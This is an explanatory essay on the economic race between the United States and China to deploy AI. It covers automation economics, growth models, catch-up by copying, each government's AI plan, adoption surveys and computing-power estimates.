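# The race between states to deploy AI for economic advantage, and how it could harm both sides

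## What is the economic race to deploy AI?

The economic race to deploy artificial intelligence (AI) is a competition between states to use AI across their economies sooner or more widely than their rivals. The United States and China are the main competitors. Deploying AI means putting it to work on a task, as when a bank uses a chatbot to answer customers, a factory uses a forecasting model to plan repairs, or a tax office uses a model to check returns. A state gets ahead when more of its firms and public services use AI effectively, regardless of who built the systems.

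The word "race" is imprecise. An essay in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that the contest has no finish line and that knowledge leaks to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. A lead in deployment is likewise temporary. Until others copy its methods, the leading country gets some years of higher output than it would otherwise have had, and whatever it builds with that output.

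### Models, weapons and the wider economy

Politicians and journalists also use "the AI race" to mean the effort to build the most capable model or the effort to field AI weapons. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* separates both from economic deployment. The race to innovate aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. In the military race, armed forces and intelligence agencies compete to use AI for faster decisions and autonomous weapons. Economic integration is the spread of AI through manufacturing, logistics, health care, finance and other industries. Kahl and Mitre also describe a contest to supply other countries with chips, data centers and models, and a "race to the bottom" on safety that they want both countries to avoid.

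A state can lead in one of these contests and trail in another. Kahl and Mitre judged in 2025 that American companies were narrowly ahead in models but that China was ahead in installing industrial robots. The American government's strategy concentrates on the most advanced models, while the Chinese government's concentrates on using AI at scale, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026).

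Some scholars think deployment matters most. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that nations rise when many sectors of their economies adopt a general-purpose technology, one with uses in most industries. He thinks this matters more than dominating a few leading industries, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of his book by Wellisz (2024). In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, McDonald and Burrows argue similarly that the ability to deploy AI at scale is the real tiebreaker. Ding's evidence comes from earlier technologies, and AI has not been in wide use long enough to test his argument.

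Deployment also differs from an arms contest because one country's success can benefit the other, whereas a better weapon in one country makes its rival less safe. A more productive factory in China may take orders from an American competitor, but it may also sell Americans cheaper goods. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a report from Donald Trump's first term, warned that a zero-sum view, in which one country's gain is always the other's loss, discourages both from coordinating on shared problems.

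The contests are still linked, because a company that sells AI to banks and factories can spend the revenue on chips and researchers for its next model, or raise capital from investors who expect such revenue. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. Companies cannot keep spending this much for long unless customers eventually pay to use the AI.

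A government with a larger economy can raise more tax to spend on ships, satellites or military research. An interview with Ding, *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, ran under the line "Economic power is the most fungible and transferable currency." But a rich state may choose to spend little on arms. Armed forces can also use some commercial technology directly. Kahl and Mitre think China has an advantage here, because its government requires civilian and military developers to work together.

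The contests can also conflict. A state that expects a war fought with AI has reason to keep its best models from foreigners and even from most of its own firms. But if the value of AI is mainly economic, a lead benefits the state only once the technology has spread through its economy, and strict secrecy hinders that spread (Leicht, 2025, *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*).

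### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

The best AI systems now work as agents, carrying out long series of steps on a computer to reach a user's goal with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tracks their progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). On largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task doubles about every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the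 human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Models are weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Everyday work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates from internal company data that, at an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart overstate the horizon on real tasks 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. Even so, much paid office work consists of short tasks that somebody can check, and systems that can do many of them are already on sale. Governments therefore have to plan for large-scale automation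 with their present budgets and labor laws. According to Kahl and Mitre, Chinese leaders see automation as a remedy for an aging workforce, while in the United States the prospect of mass unemployment is a potential source of instability.

### A firm replaces ten clerks

Firms can deploy AI to replace workers or to help them. A hypothetical firm processes 100,000 invoices a year for other businesses at $12 each. It employs ten clerks at $50,000 a year and two supervisors at $75,000. The owners dismiss the clerks and pay $200,000 a year for software that does the same work. This is automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that people used to do for pay. If the owners had instead given the clerks software that caught their mistakes, they would still have deployed AI but kept all ten.

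| Per year | Ten clerks | Software, old price | Software, after competitors buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per invoice | $12 | $12 | $9 |
| Sales | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $900,000 |
| Clerks' wages | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Supervisors' wages | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Software | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Other purchases | $350,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Profit | $200,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |

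The firm still handles 100,000 invoices, now with two people instead of twelve. Its labor productivity, the output per worker or per hour of work, has risen sixfold. The clerks have lost $500,000 in wages, of which $200,000 goes to the software company and $300,000 to the owners as extra profit. The price customers pay has not changed yet.

The invoice firm's rise in productivity does not by itself raise gross domestic product (GDP), which is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year and the main measure governments use to compare economies. To avoid counting the same work twice, statisticians credit each firm with its sales minus what it buys from other firms. The invoice firm added $850,000 to GDP when it had clerks. It now adds $650,000, and the software company adds the other $200,000 (assuming it buys nothing from other firms), so the total is unchanged. If each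 clerk then finds a job that adds $50,000 a year, GDP will be $500,000 higher than before. GDP can also grow if cheaper processing leads customers to order more. If the software company is foreign, its $200,000 counts toward another country's GDP, which is one reason governments care who supplies the systems as well as who uses them.

Competitors soon buy the same software and cut their prices to win business, so the invoice firm has to cut its own price to $9. Its profit falls back to $200,000, and its customers now save a total of $300,000 a year. This is an example of diffusion, the economists' term for the spread of a technology to users, firms and countries other than those that developed it. Here it moves the gain from the firm's owners to its customers. The clerks gain only if they find new work or buy things that have become cheaper.

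Diffusion across a whole economy can be slow. *The AI Race Through a Geopolitical Lens*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, says that electricity took three to four decades to raise productivity, and that productivity tends to fall at first when a general-purpose technology arrives. According to the article, a deployment race is also hard to score. Patents, research budgets and notable models are mostly easy to count, but a country's capacity for diffusion is harder to measure because it depends on such things as the share of companies that use AI and the movement of skilled people between universities, start-ups and established industry.

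### How sensible choices can add up badly

The owners of the invoice firm considered only the firm's own finances when they bought the software. Taxpayers now fund the clerks' unemployment benefits, and the café where they ate lunch has lost ten regular customers. These effects are externalities, which are costs or benefits of a decision that fall on someone other than the decision-maker. Competitors who watched the firm's trial, for example, benefited by learning at no cost which software works.

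Suppose the firm has a single rival with identical accounts. If the rival keeps its clerks, buying the software raises the firm's profit from $200,000 to $500,000 at the old price. If the rival has already bought the software and charges $9, the firm must match that price, and it would lose $100,000 a year with clerks but earn $200,000 with the software. Buying is better in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice for a player whatever the other players do.

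Once both firms have the software, neither owner can earn more by going back to using only clerks. Economists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, when no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily a good result. In this one, both firms earn $200,000, the same as before, and twenty clerks are out of work.

The deployment race poses the same puzzle with two governments in place of the two owners. Each may have good reason to deploy AI faster whatever the other does, yet both countries may end up worse off than if both had held back. Regulation is one example. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the belief, found in both the United States and China, that a state must outrun its adversary and should therefore minimize rules that slow its own developers. In 2025, US senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing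 on the AI race and said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." A state that drops a safety rule may speed up its companies. If its rival then drops the same rule, the advantage disappears, and people in both countries lose whatever protection the rule gave them.

Competition between the two invoice firms saved their customers $600,000 a year, and competition between governments could likewise bring people cheaper goods or better medicine. Whether two countries lose overall depends on whether the wasted spending, lost jobs and added danger outweigh those gains.

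The race also depends on what each government believes about the other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, and that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly finds that China's public statements and behavior do not obviously suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before the United States. But it warns that China may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. Both works are about building the most capable systems, but beliefs about a rival could also drive a race to deploy AI. One government may mistake its rival's ordinary industrial policy for a bid for supremacy and respond with a crash program of its own.

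## What would a state lose by falling behind?

A state that deploys AI late may lose only a few years of extra output. At worst, it becomes a minor economy beside a rival whose lead keeps growing. The size of the loss depends on how much AI raises output and how fast latecomers can copy the leader.

### A second Great Divergence

When Britain and then other countries industrialized, their economies began to grow much faster than the rest of the world's, a split historians call the Great Divergence. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and raises the prospect of a second divergence, led by the countries that embrace AI. Many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones over the past 25 years, and a second divergence would reverse that trend. The Council advises a US president who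 has promised to win the AI race, but its report takes its estimates of AI's effect on GDP from outside economists and companies.

Estimates of how much AI will enlarge an economy run from about 1% to 45%. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to make the US economy 0.9% to 1.6% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be. Goldman Sachs expects a gain of 7% for the world economy over the same period. A Bank for International Settlements working paper gives the highest range, 20% to 45%, which applies if AI affects every industry at least somewhat. For comparison, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation estimated in 2010 that the information technology revolution had raised US GDP by about 14%.

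These figures all describe the gain from having AI, and the loss from getting it late is smaller. Suppose AI adds 7% to one country's output in equal steps over ten years, and a second country starts three years later. For most of the decade, the second country produces about 2% less than it would have if it had started on time. On a GDP of $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States, the loss is about $600 billion a year. Three years after the first country finishes, the second has the full 7% too. If the total gain is 45%, the loss from the same delay reaches about $4 trillion a year at its worst, but the gap still closes.

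The Council leaves out AI that could do everything a person can, a topic it considers important but outside its scope. It cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which such machines raise growth to 45% a year. An economy growing at that rate would be 41 times its original size after ten years, a far larger effect than a one-time gain of 45%. In January 2026, the Council wrote that AI agents were still unable to carry out substantive projects by themselves. Agents can now finish much longer tasks, so this case has become harder to leave out.

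### How a lead could grow by itself

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether the leading country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. The essay was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Davidson describes the conclusions as tentative.

The argument is that labor limits growth today, because a country can spend its output on more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. AGI and capable robots would remove this limit, since chips and robots would do the work. More output would pay for more chips and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger, which economists call superexponential growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

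Davidson represents the pattern with a formula:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's initial output, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size raises growth. The economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose k = 0.001 and two countries start with outputs of 30 and 20. In trillions of dollars, these are close to the current outputs of the United States and China.

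| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's output ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3% | 20 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 75 | 7.5% | 33.3 | 3.3% | 2.25 |
| 30 | 300 | 30% | 50 | 5% | 6 |

If both economies had ordinary exponential growth of 3% a year, the leader would always be 1.5 times as large as the follower, and after 30 years they would produce about 73 and 49. Under the superexponential formula, the follower more than doubles its output in 30 years, but its share of the two countries' combined output falls from 40% to 14%.

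The formula cannot hold for long, because it gives the leader infinite output shortly after year 33, and a real economy would run short of energy, land or materials first. The value of k is also invented. Davidson notes that for one country to reach the vast majority of world output, its output would eventually have to double every couple of years, and thinks advanced technology could ultimately allow doubling in weeks.

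### Trade and foreign suppliers

The formula treats each country as a closed economy. Davidson argues that the trading bloc is a better unit of analysis, because countries that trade freely share inputs and ideas. If the illustration included a third country with an output of 20 that traded freely with the follower, the two would count as an economy of 40. After 20 years they would produce 200, while the leader, trading with nobody, would produce 75. A country can therefore outgrow the rest of the world in this way only if it starts with more than half of world output.

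The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take it past half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. A share of a quarter cannot itself rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would make up 73% of the total. Getting from a quarter to a half requires a long existing lead, so superexponential growth alone cannot explain it. Passing half is easier for a bloc, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than that, so a state outside such a bloc has more to fear than one facing a single rival.

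A further objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and on many other steps in different countries. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to recreate all of that itself. Davidson supposes that the break cuts every country's output to a third. If the United States had more than half of the world's output before the break, it would still have more than half afterward, and if its output then doubled each year, it would recover in about 19 months. It might not even have to cut off trade, because other countries, knowing that it could manage alone, might accept terms that let it pull ahead. It could also separate gradually, so that its output never falls.

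This reply holds only if every country suffers equally. If a leader with 60% of world output shrank to a third of its former size and the rest of the world shrank to half, the two would have equal output. A state that leads in AI but buys its essential machines abroad could suffer more than its suppliers, so controlling a few scarce inputs protects a country. Patterson (2026), in *AI's Economic Winners*, similarly expects some countries that gain little from AI overall to keep bargaining power because they dominate an input that AI requires.

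### Copying the leader

Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. A leader has to discover new technology, while a follower can buy it, take it apart or work from published descriptions. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it released a graph showing how the results improved with more computing power. According to Davidson, even that graph made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Customers who buy access to a company's model can also train their own models on its answers.

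Companies in the leading country would have strong reasons to sell abroad. AI supplies thinking, but production also takes factories, raw materials and, at first, manual labor, most of which are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI instructs German workers on how to make robots with their existing machines. The German firm may keep most of the gains if several AI companies compete for the contract, but a single AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of them. In both cases the robots are in Germany and build the next generation there.

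To stop this, the leading state's government would have to forbid sales that make its own country richer. Davidson thinks that would take a large and well-coordinated effort, and sees two ways it could happen. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and control trade. More probably, the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian states, and American controls on chip exports have to some extent begun that effort. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead.

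### Would a bloc hold together?

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Suppose 100 people control equal shares of world output. If 51 of them trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this may prefer that no group breaks away.

Davidson doubts that the fear of a precedent would stop a determined leader. A single country does not face the problem, because its government can prevent regions from splitting off. Countries in a bloc might rely on a shared ideology such as democracy, or use AI to make promises that they cannot break. Some might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. The argument about a single country is convincing, but shared ideology looks less reliable, given that the United States has recently imposed tariffs on its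 democratic allies.

### Where being first matters

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, doubts that most of the economy needs the best AI. In *Who'll win AI race?*, an interview with Sweet (2026), he compared the leading laboratories to builders of ever faster cars. A racing driver may need a car that goes 500 miles an hour, but one that goes 100 serves most people just as well. Furman thinks the best model matters in cybersecurity, espionage and some advanced research, where the second best may be no use. Having the best model also affects the stock market value of AI companies, and therefore who becomes rich from owning them.

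Furman expects a lead in AI to bring less advantage than Google's or Facebook's lead did. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, so a small lead grew until one company dominated. A person can use Claude while a friend uses ChatGPT, and switch between them fairly easily. Furman also expects the United States and China to keep copying from each other, so a discovery in one country will benefit the other.

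The comparison with cars may understate the value of a better model, because a better model can do work that an older one fails at, while a faster car only makes the same journey in less time. If the newest systems could replace engineers while last year's could replace only clerks, many more firms would want the newest. But a follower would still have last year's systems and could do everything with them that the leader could do a year ago.

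The gaps between countries' AI models have been short. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a Microsoft report which found that only seven countries made the top 200 models, and that the last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that if an American laboratory built superintelligence, Chinese laboratories could probably follow closely unless the advantage was immediately decisive. INSEAD Knowledge, however, expects China to struggle to catch up if the United States reaches AGI within a few years.

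### How countries have caught up

Countries that fall behind have often recovered by copying. Britain industrialized slowly because it had to work everything out for the first time. By learning from the countries ahead of them, Japan grew faster than Britain, South Korea faster than Japan, and China faster still, according to The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops*. Latecomers could import foreign machines and expertise and sell to customers who were already rich.

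Catching up is not automatic, though. In the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level, and its total output reached 71%. It then fell back. Japan's economy grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019, while China's grew by about 9.5%. China's total output is now around 65% of America's, a little below Japan's peak. These figures come from *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a debate about Ding's work. In it, the political scientist David Kang blames Japan's stagnation mainly on its failure to reform its economy. He also thinks Japan was too small to overtake the United States. China has four times the American population, so it can match America's total output with only a quarter of the output per person.

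Ding rejects this arithmetic because a large population also consumes much of what it produces. Ding thinks a powerful state needs an economy that is both large and efficient. By that standard, a state with a huge workforce and many inventions can still fall behind.

### Spreading technology at home

Ding's historical cases help explain why the countries that invent a technology have not always gained the most from it. Germany made the famous advances in chemistry in the late 19th century, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across many more industries and overtook Britain. A century later, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but American firms used computers more widely. Ding has also compared the rise of the United States with the Soviet Union's early postwar years, and concludes that a state's capacity to adopt innovations predicts its long-term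 growth better than its capacity to produce them.

Ding proposes that a general-purpose technology spreads through training, when many ordinary engineers learn how to fit it to their own industries. In industrial Britain, mechanics' institutes taught them through evening lectures. In the computer age, universities created computer science degrees. A government that followed Ding's advice would worry less about foreigners stealing its best models and more about whether a small manufacturer could hire somebody to install one. Ding thinks that the United States is well placed to win on this measure, but that its officials worry too much about leaks to China.

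The political scientist Daniel Drezner objects that people can often recognize a general-purpose technology only after it has transformed an economy, and that the benefits take decades to arrive, which is further ahead than most politicians plan. Ding replies that researchers can identify candidates early, for instance by counting the fields whose patents mention a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers quickly and might drive its own spread. This is a serious problem for applying Ding's theory to AI, because if AI agents can install and adapt other AI, a country may no longer need the broad base of trained engineers that decided the earlier contests.

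Domestic weaknesses other than a lack of engineers can also keep a country from benefiting from its lead. Patterson thinks the countries with the best models will not necessarily gain most, because labor markets, public finances, access to capital and popular acceptance of AI matter just as much. Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* that China's system of economic governance and a cycle of weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices will hold the country back. If customers are not buying what Chinese factories already make, AI that lets the factories make more will add little to output.

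### Copying when AIs hold the knowledge

Some readers of Davidson's essay think it overestimates how well copying would work after AGI. People leak secrets, take products apart and set up new production lines at human speed. If AI made the leader's technology advance 100 times faster than usual, a product that took rivals six months to copy would be the equivalent of 50 years out of date when they finished. Fewer secrets would leak, too. A foreign spy can get a job at a company of human engineers, but not in a data center where AIs do all the research. The leader's AI could also better protect its computers from hackers.

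Davidson replied that copying would speed up too if the followers had strong AI of their own. A copier starts with clues, such as the finished product, so AI should help it at least as much as it helps an inventor who starts with nothing. Davidson also suspects that sales and publications spread more technology than spies do. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson accepts that if AI were improving very quickly, AI six months behind the leader's might be too weak for the followers to keep up. But improvements in software must slow eventually. If the leader still needed many years to build factories and robots, its rivals could obtain equally good AI in time to compete.

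No economy has ever grown this fast, so neither side of the debate has a precedent to cite. The critics are right that a six-month lag matters more when technology advances faster. Their case is weaker if the leader's companies rent their best AI to foreigners, as American companies do today, because foreign engineers could then use it to copy the leader's products.

Automation could weaken catch-up growth in another way. Poor countries have grown by offering workers whom foreign machines and know-how could quickly make more productive. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this advantage disappears if machines can do all the work. Korinek and Stiglitz gave an early version of this warning in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), where they feared that labor-saving technology that lets a few winners take most of the market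 could reverse the gains developing countries had made through trade.

Low wages can also delay automation. A technical note from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, models firms that automate a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a person. A machine that costs $10 an hour would replace a worker paid $30 but not one paid $5. Firms in a lower-wage country would therefore wait for the machine to get cheaper, even if they could buy it on the same day as firms elsewhere. Wages are not the only factor, because China leads the United States in installing industrial robots although its workers earn less.

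### When a lead lasts and when it fades

How much a state loses by a delay depends on how fast the leader is growing. The table below assumes that the follower takes the same path as the leader, one or five years later. A growth rate of 3% a year is about normal for a healthy rich economy. The model that Coefficient Giving published uses 18% for a fully automated economy, after a transition that takes the United States about 15 years. The 45% rate is Hanson's, and in the last row the economy doubles every year.

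| Annual growth | Follower's shortfall, one year behind | Follower's shortfall, five years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 14% |
| 18% | 15% | 56% |
| 45% | 31% | 84% |
| 100% | 50% | 97% |

At today's growth rates, a state that stays a year behind the leader loses little. If output doubles every year, a state with the same lag has an economy half the size of the leader's, but its share of output stays constant as long as the lag doesn't grow. The leader ends up with nearly all output only if the follower falls further behind each year, as it does under Davidson's formula.

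That could happen if growth kept accelerating and the leader, or its bloc, already had more than half of world output. The leader would also have to make enough of its own essential equipment, and its government would have to stop companies from selling the technology abroad. A lead is more likely to last if followers need human engineers to copy products designed by AI. Davidson expects a lot of technology to spread abroad if these conditions aren't met.

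Even a temporary lead could leave lasting advantages. *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that the productivity surge that began in the 1990s left the US economy 14% larger by 2003. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia were among the winners, and they now supply much of the computing, research and chips behind American AI. Other countries soon had computers too, but they did not get companies like these.

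Davidson describes a more extreme version in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was briefly far ahead might claim most of the rest, and then keep its economic lead after others had caught up with its technology. It could do this only if other states let it, and nuclear weapons let some of them resist even a much richer rival. The United States cannot dictate to Russia, for example, although the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's.

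A state's lead in AI fades if growth stays near its present pace, good models are cheap and easy to switch between, and companies sell to anyone who pays. Other states then get the technology within months or a few years, and how much they gain depends on whether their firms can use it. A state that is behind loses some income while it catches up, and perhaps the chance to own the most valuable companies. It can lose more if it fails to train people or if its consumers cannot afford what its factories make, but both problems can occur even when no rival is ahead.

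## Are the United States and China running the same race?

The US government's published AI plan is mostly about keeping the lead in the technology and selling it abroad, while the Chinese government's is mostly about getting firms and public services to use it. The two countries still compete directly for chips and foreign customers, so analysts disagree about whether they are in one race.

### The American plan

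In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* under the heading "Winning the Race". Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025). The law firm Katten (2025) counts more than 90 federal actions in it. The goals are nonbinding, but the plan directs agencies to remove regulations that may slow AI down (McDermott Will & Emery, *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, 2025).

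The US government leaves most of the spending to companies. Microsoft alone invested about $80 billion in AI in 2025, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest just over $53 billion in three years, according to Chan's testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). R. David Edelman, a technology adviser in the Obama White House who now works at MIT, made a rough judgment in a Brookings podcast with Chan, *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), that Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon probably generate more spare cash than the Chinese Communist Party could direct to AI. If he is right, the usual fear that a state-run economy will outspend private firms on a national priority does not apply here.

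The plan also tells the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on exporting American AI. Foreign customers who build their business on American systems may keep paying for them for years. But buyers have to trust the supplier, and Edelman found European officials worried that the United States might shut off the models their companies depend on.

### The Chinese plan

In August 2025, China's cabinet released its guideline for the "AI Plus" initiative (State Council, 2025). It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and global cooperation. The government wants the adoption rate of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027, according to China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), and 90% by 2030, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

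These targets may be easier to meet than they sound. They group smart devices with AI agents, so a family that replaces its phones might count toward them even if nobody in it uses AI at work. A country could reach 90% this way without its factories or hospitals producing more.

China's government has more specific plans for some sectors. In manufacturing, it intends to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, presumably as examples for other firms to copy, according to CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. The *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, also translated by CSET, covers schools. Klaassen and McDonald's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* reports that China already has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and that 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's models. These figures only count places, so a hospital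 that uses AI to register patients counts the same as one that uses it to read X-rays.

China's government and AI companies both favor open-weight models. A company that releases one publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. Most leading American companies keep these numbers secret and charge for access, which earns far more money, but free models spread faster. Chan says Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Some American companies have privately told Edelman that they are uneasy about Chinese models but use them because they cost 5% as much. China's open models therefore also speed up deployment in the United States.

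### Who uses AI more?

Surveys disagree about whether the United States and China are running the same race. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares three of them and adds figures on industrial robots.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations using generative AI, July 2024 (SAS and Coleman Parkes) | 83% | 65% |
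| Survey respondents using AI, March 2025 (McKinsey) | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Working-age people using AI, November 2025 (Microsoft) | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Number of working-age users, from Microsoft's percentages | 150 million | 58 million |
| Industrial robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

The SAS survey counts organizations, so a company where one team uses a chatbot may count the same as one that has reorganized around AI. When SAS asked about full implementation, the United States was slightly ahead. McKinsey's totals for Greater China and North America are nearly equal, but a larger share of North American respondents also used AI privately. In Greater China, 25% of respondents used AI regularly for work only and another 31% used it both at work and privately. In North America, the figures were 15% and 42%.

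Microsoft counted people instead of firms. Working-age Americans are more likely to use AI than working-age people in China, but China has 2.6 times as many users because its population is much larger. The share of people who use AI is a better guide to how widely it is used in ordinary jobs, while the total number of users matters more to a company that wants customers or their data.

China's lead in robots looks clearer, at five to one. Klaassen and McDonald add that China has passed Germany and Japan in robot density, the number of robots per worker. But they also put manufacturing employment at about 105 million in China and 13 million in the United States, which works out to about 19 robots per 1,000 workers in China and about 30 in the United States. Rankings that put China near the top probably use a narrower count of its workers. Many industrial robots also repeat fixed movements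 without AI, so the number of robots measures automation in general.

Klaassen and McDonald expect public trust in AI to help China. They cite a 2025 poll in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. Yet Americans use AI more than people in China do, according to Microsoft's figures, so distrust has not kept them from trying it. Distrust may matter more when a government wants to put AI into hospitals or schools, where people cannot easily opt out.

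All these adoption figures are from before 2026, when agents became able to do much longer tasks. Adoption is also a poor guide to benefit. Klaassen and McDonald cite an MIT report in which 95% of AI deployments in the United States had no measurable effect on profit or loss. The two countries also use each other's products. CSIS points out that some American adoption is of Chinese models, so anyone who simply compares the two countries' figures credits the United States with a success that is partly China's.

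Counts of skilled people are not decisive either. Around 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32% for American ones, according to an estimate in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*. Rebecca Patterson says there that it is too early to assume the United States will be the economic winner from AI. Edelman would still bet on the United States for new inventions, because it attracts researchers from around the world, but thinks it may spread them through its economy more slowly.

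### Who has more computing power?

The two countries' ranking in computing power is clear. Every answer from a chatbot and every step by an agent takes time on a chip, so a country needs chips to use AI as well as to develop it. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they do this by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100.

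*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI examined one of China's largest data centers, in Inner Mongolia. The researchers used purchased satellite images to identify the cooling units on and around the buildings. From the number and size of these units, they estimated how much heat each building could remove, and so how much electricity its computers could use. They left out one zone with few cooling towers, because AI chips need a lot of cooling. Three of the remaining four buildings showed signs of operating. The researchers then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

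The Horinger data center has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the 910B. A 910C is about three quarters as fast as an H100, and the total comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2, so even the high end is far smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

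Comparing one data center from each country may not reflect the national gap, since China might have spread its chips over more sites. But Huawei's sales suggest that the national gap is large too. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips. Together they have about as much computing power as 690,000 H100s, which is less than Colossus 2 has. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

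China's strength is electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan, and over four years it has built the equivalent of the whole American power grid. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests this could help China narrow the gap. Huawei links large numbers of slower chips into one system, which uses more power than Nvidia's equipment for the same work, and cheap electricity makes that affordable. Huawei still needs the chips, while American companies can buy chips but may wait years for a connection to the grid.

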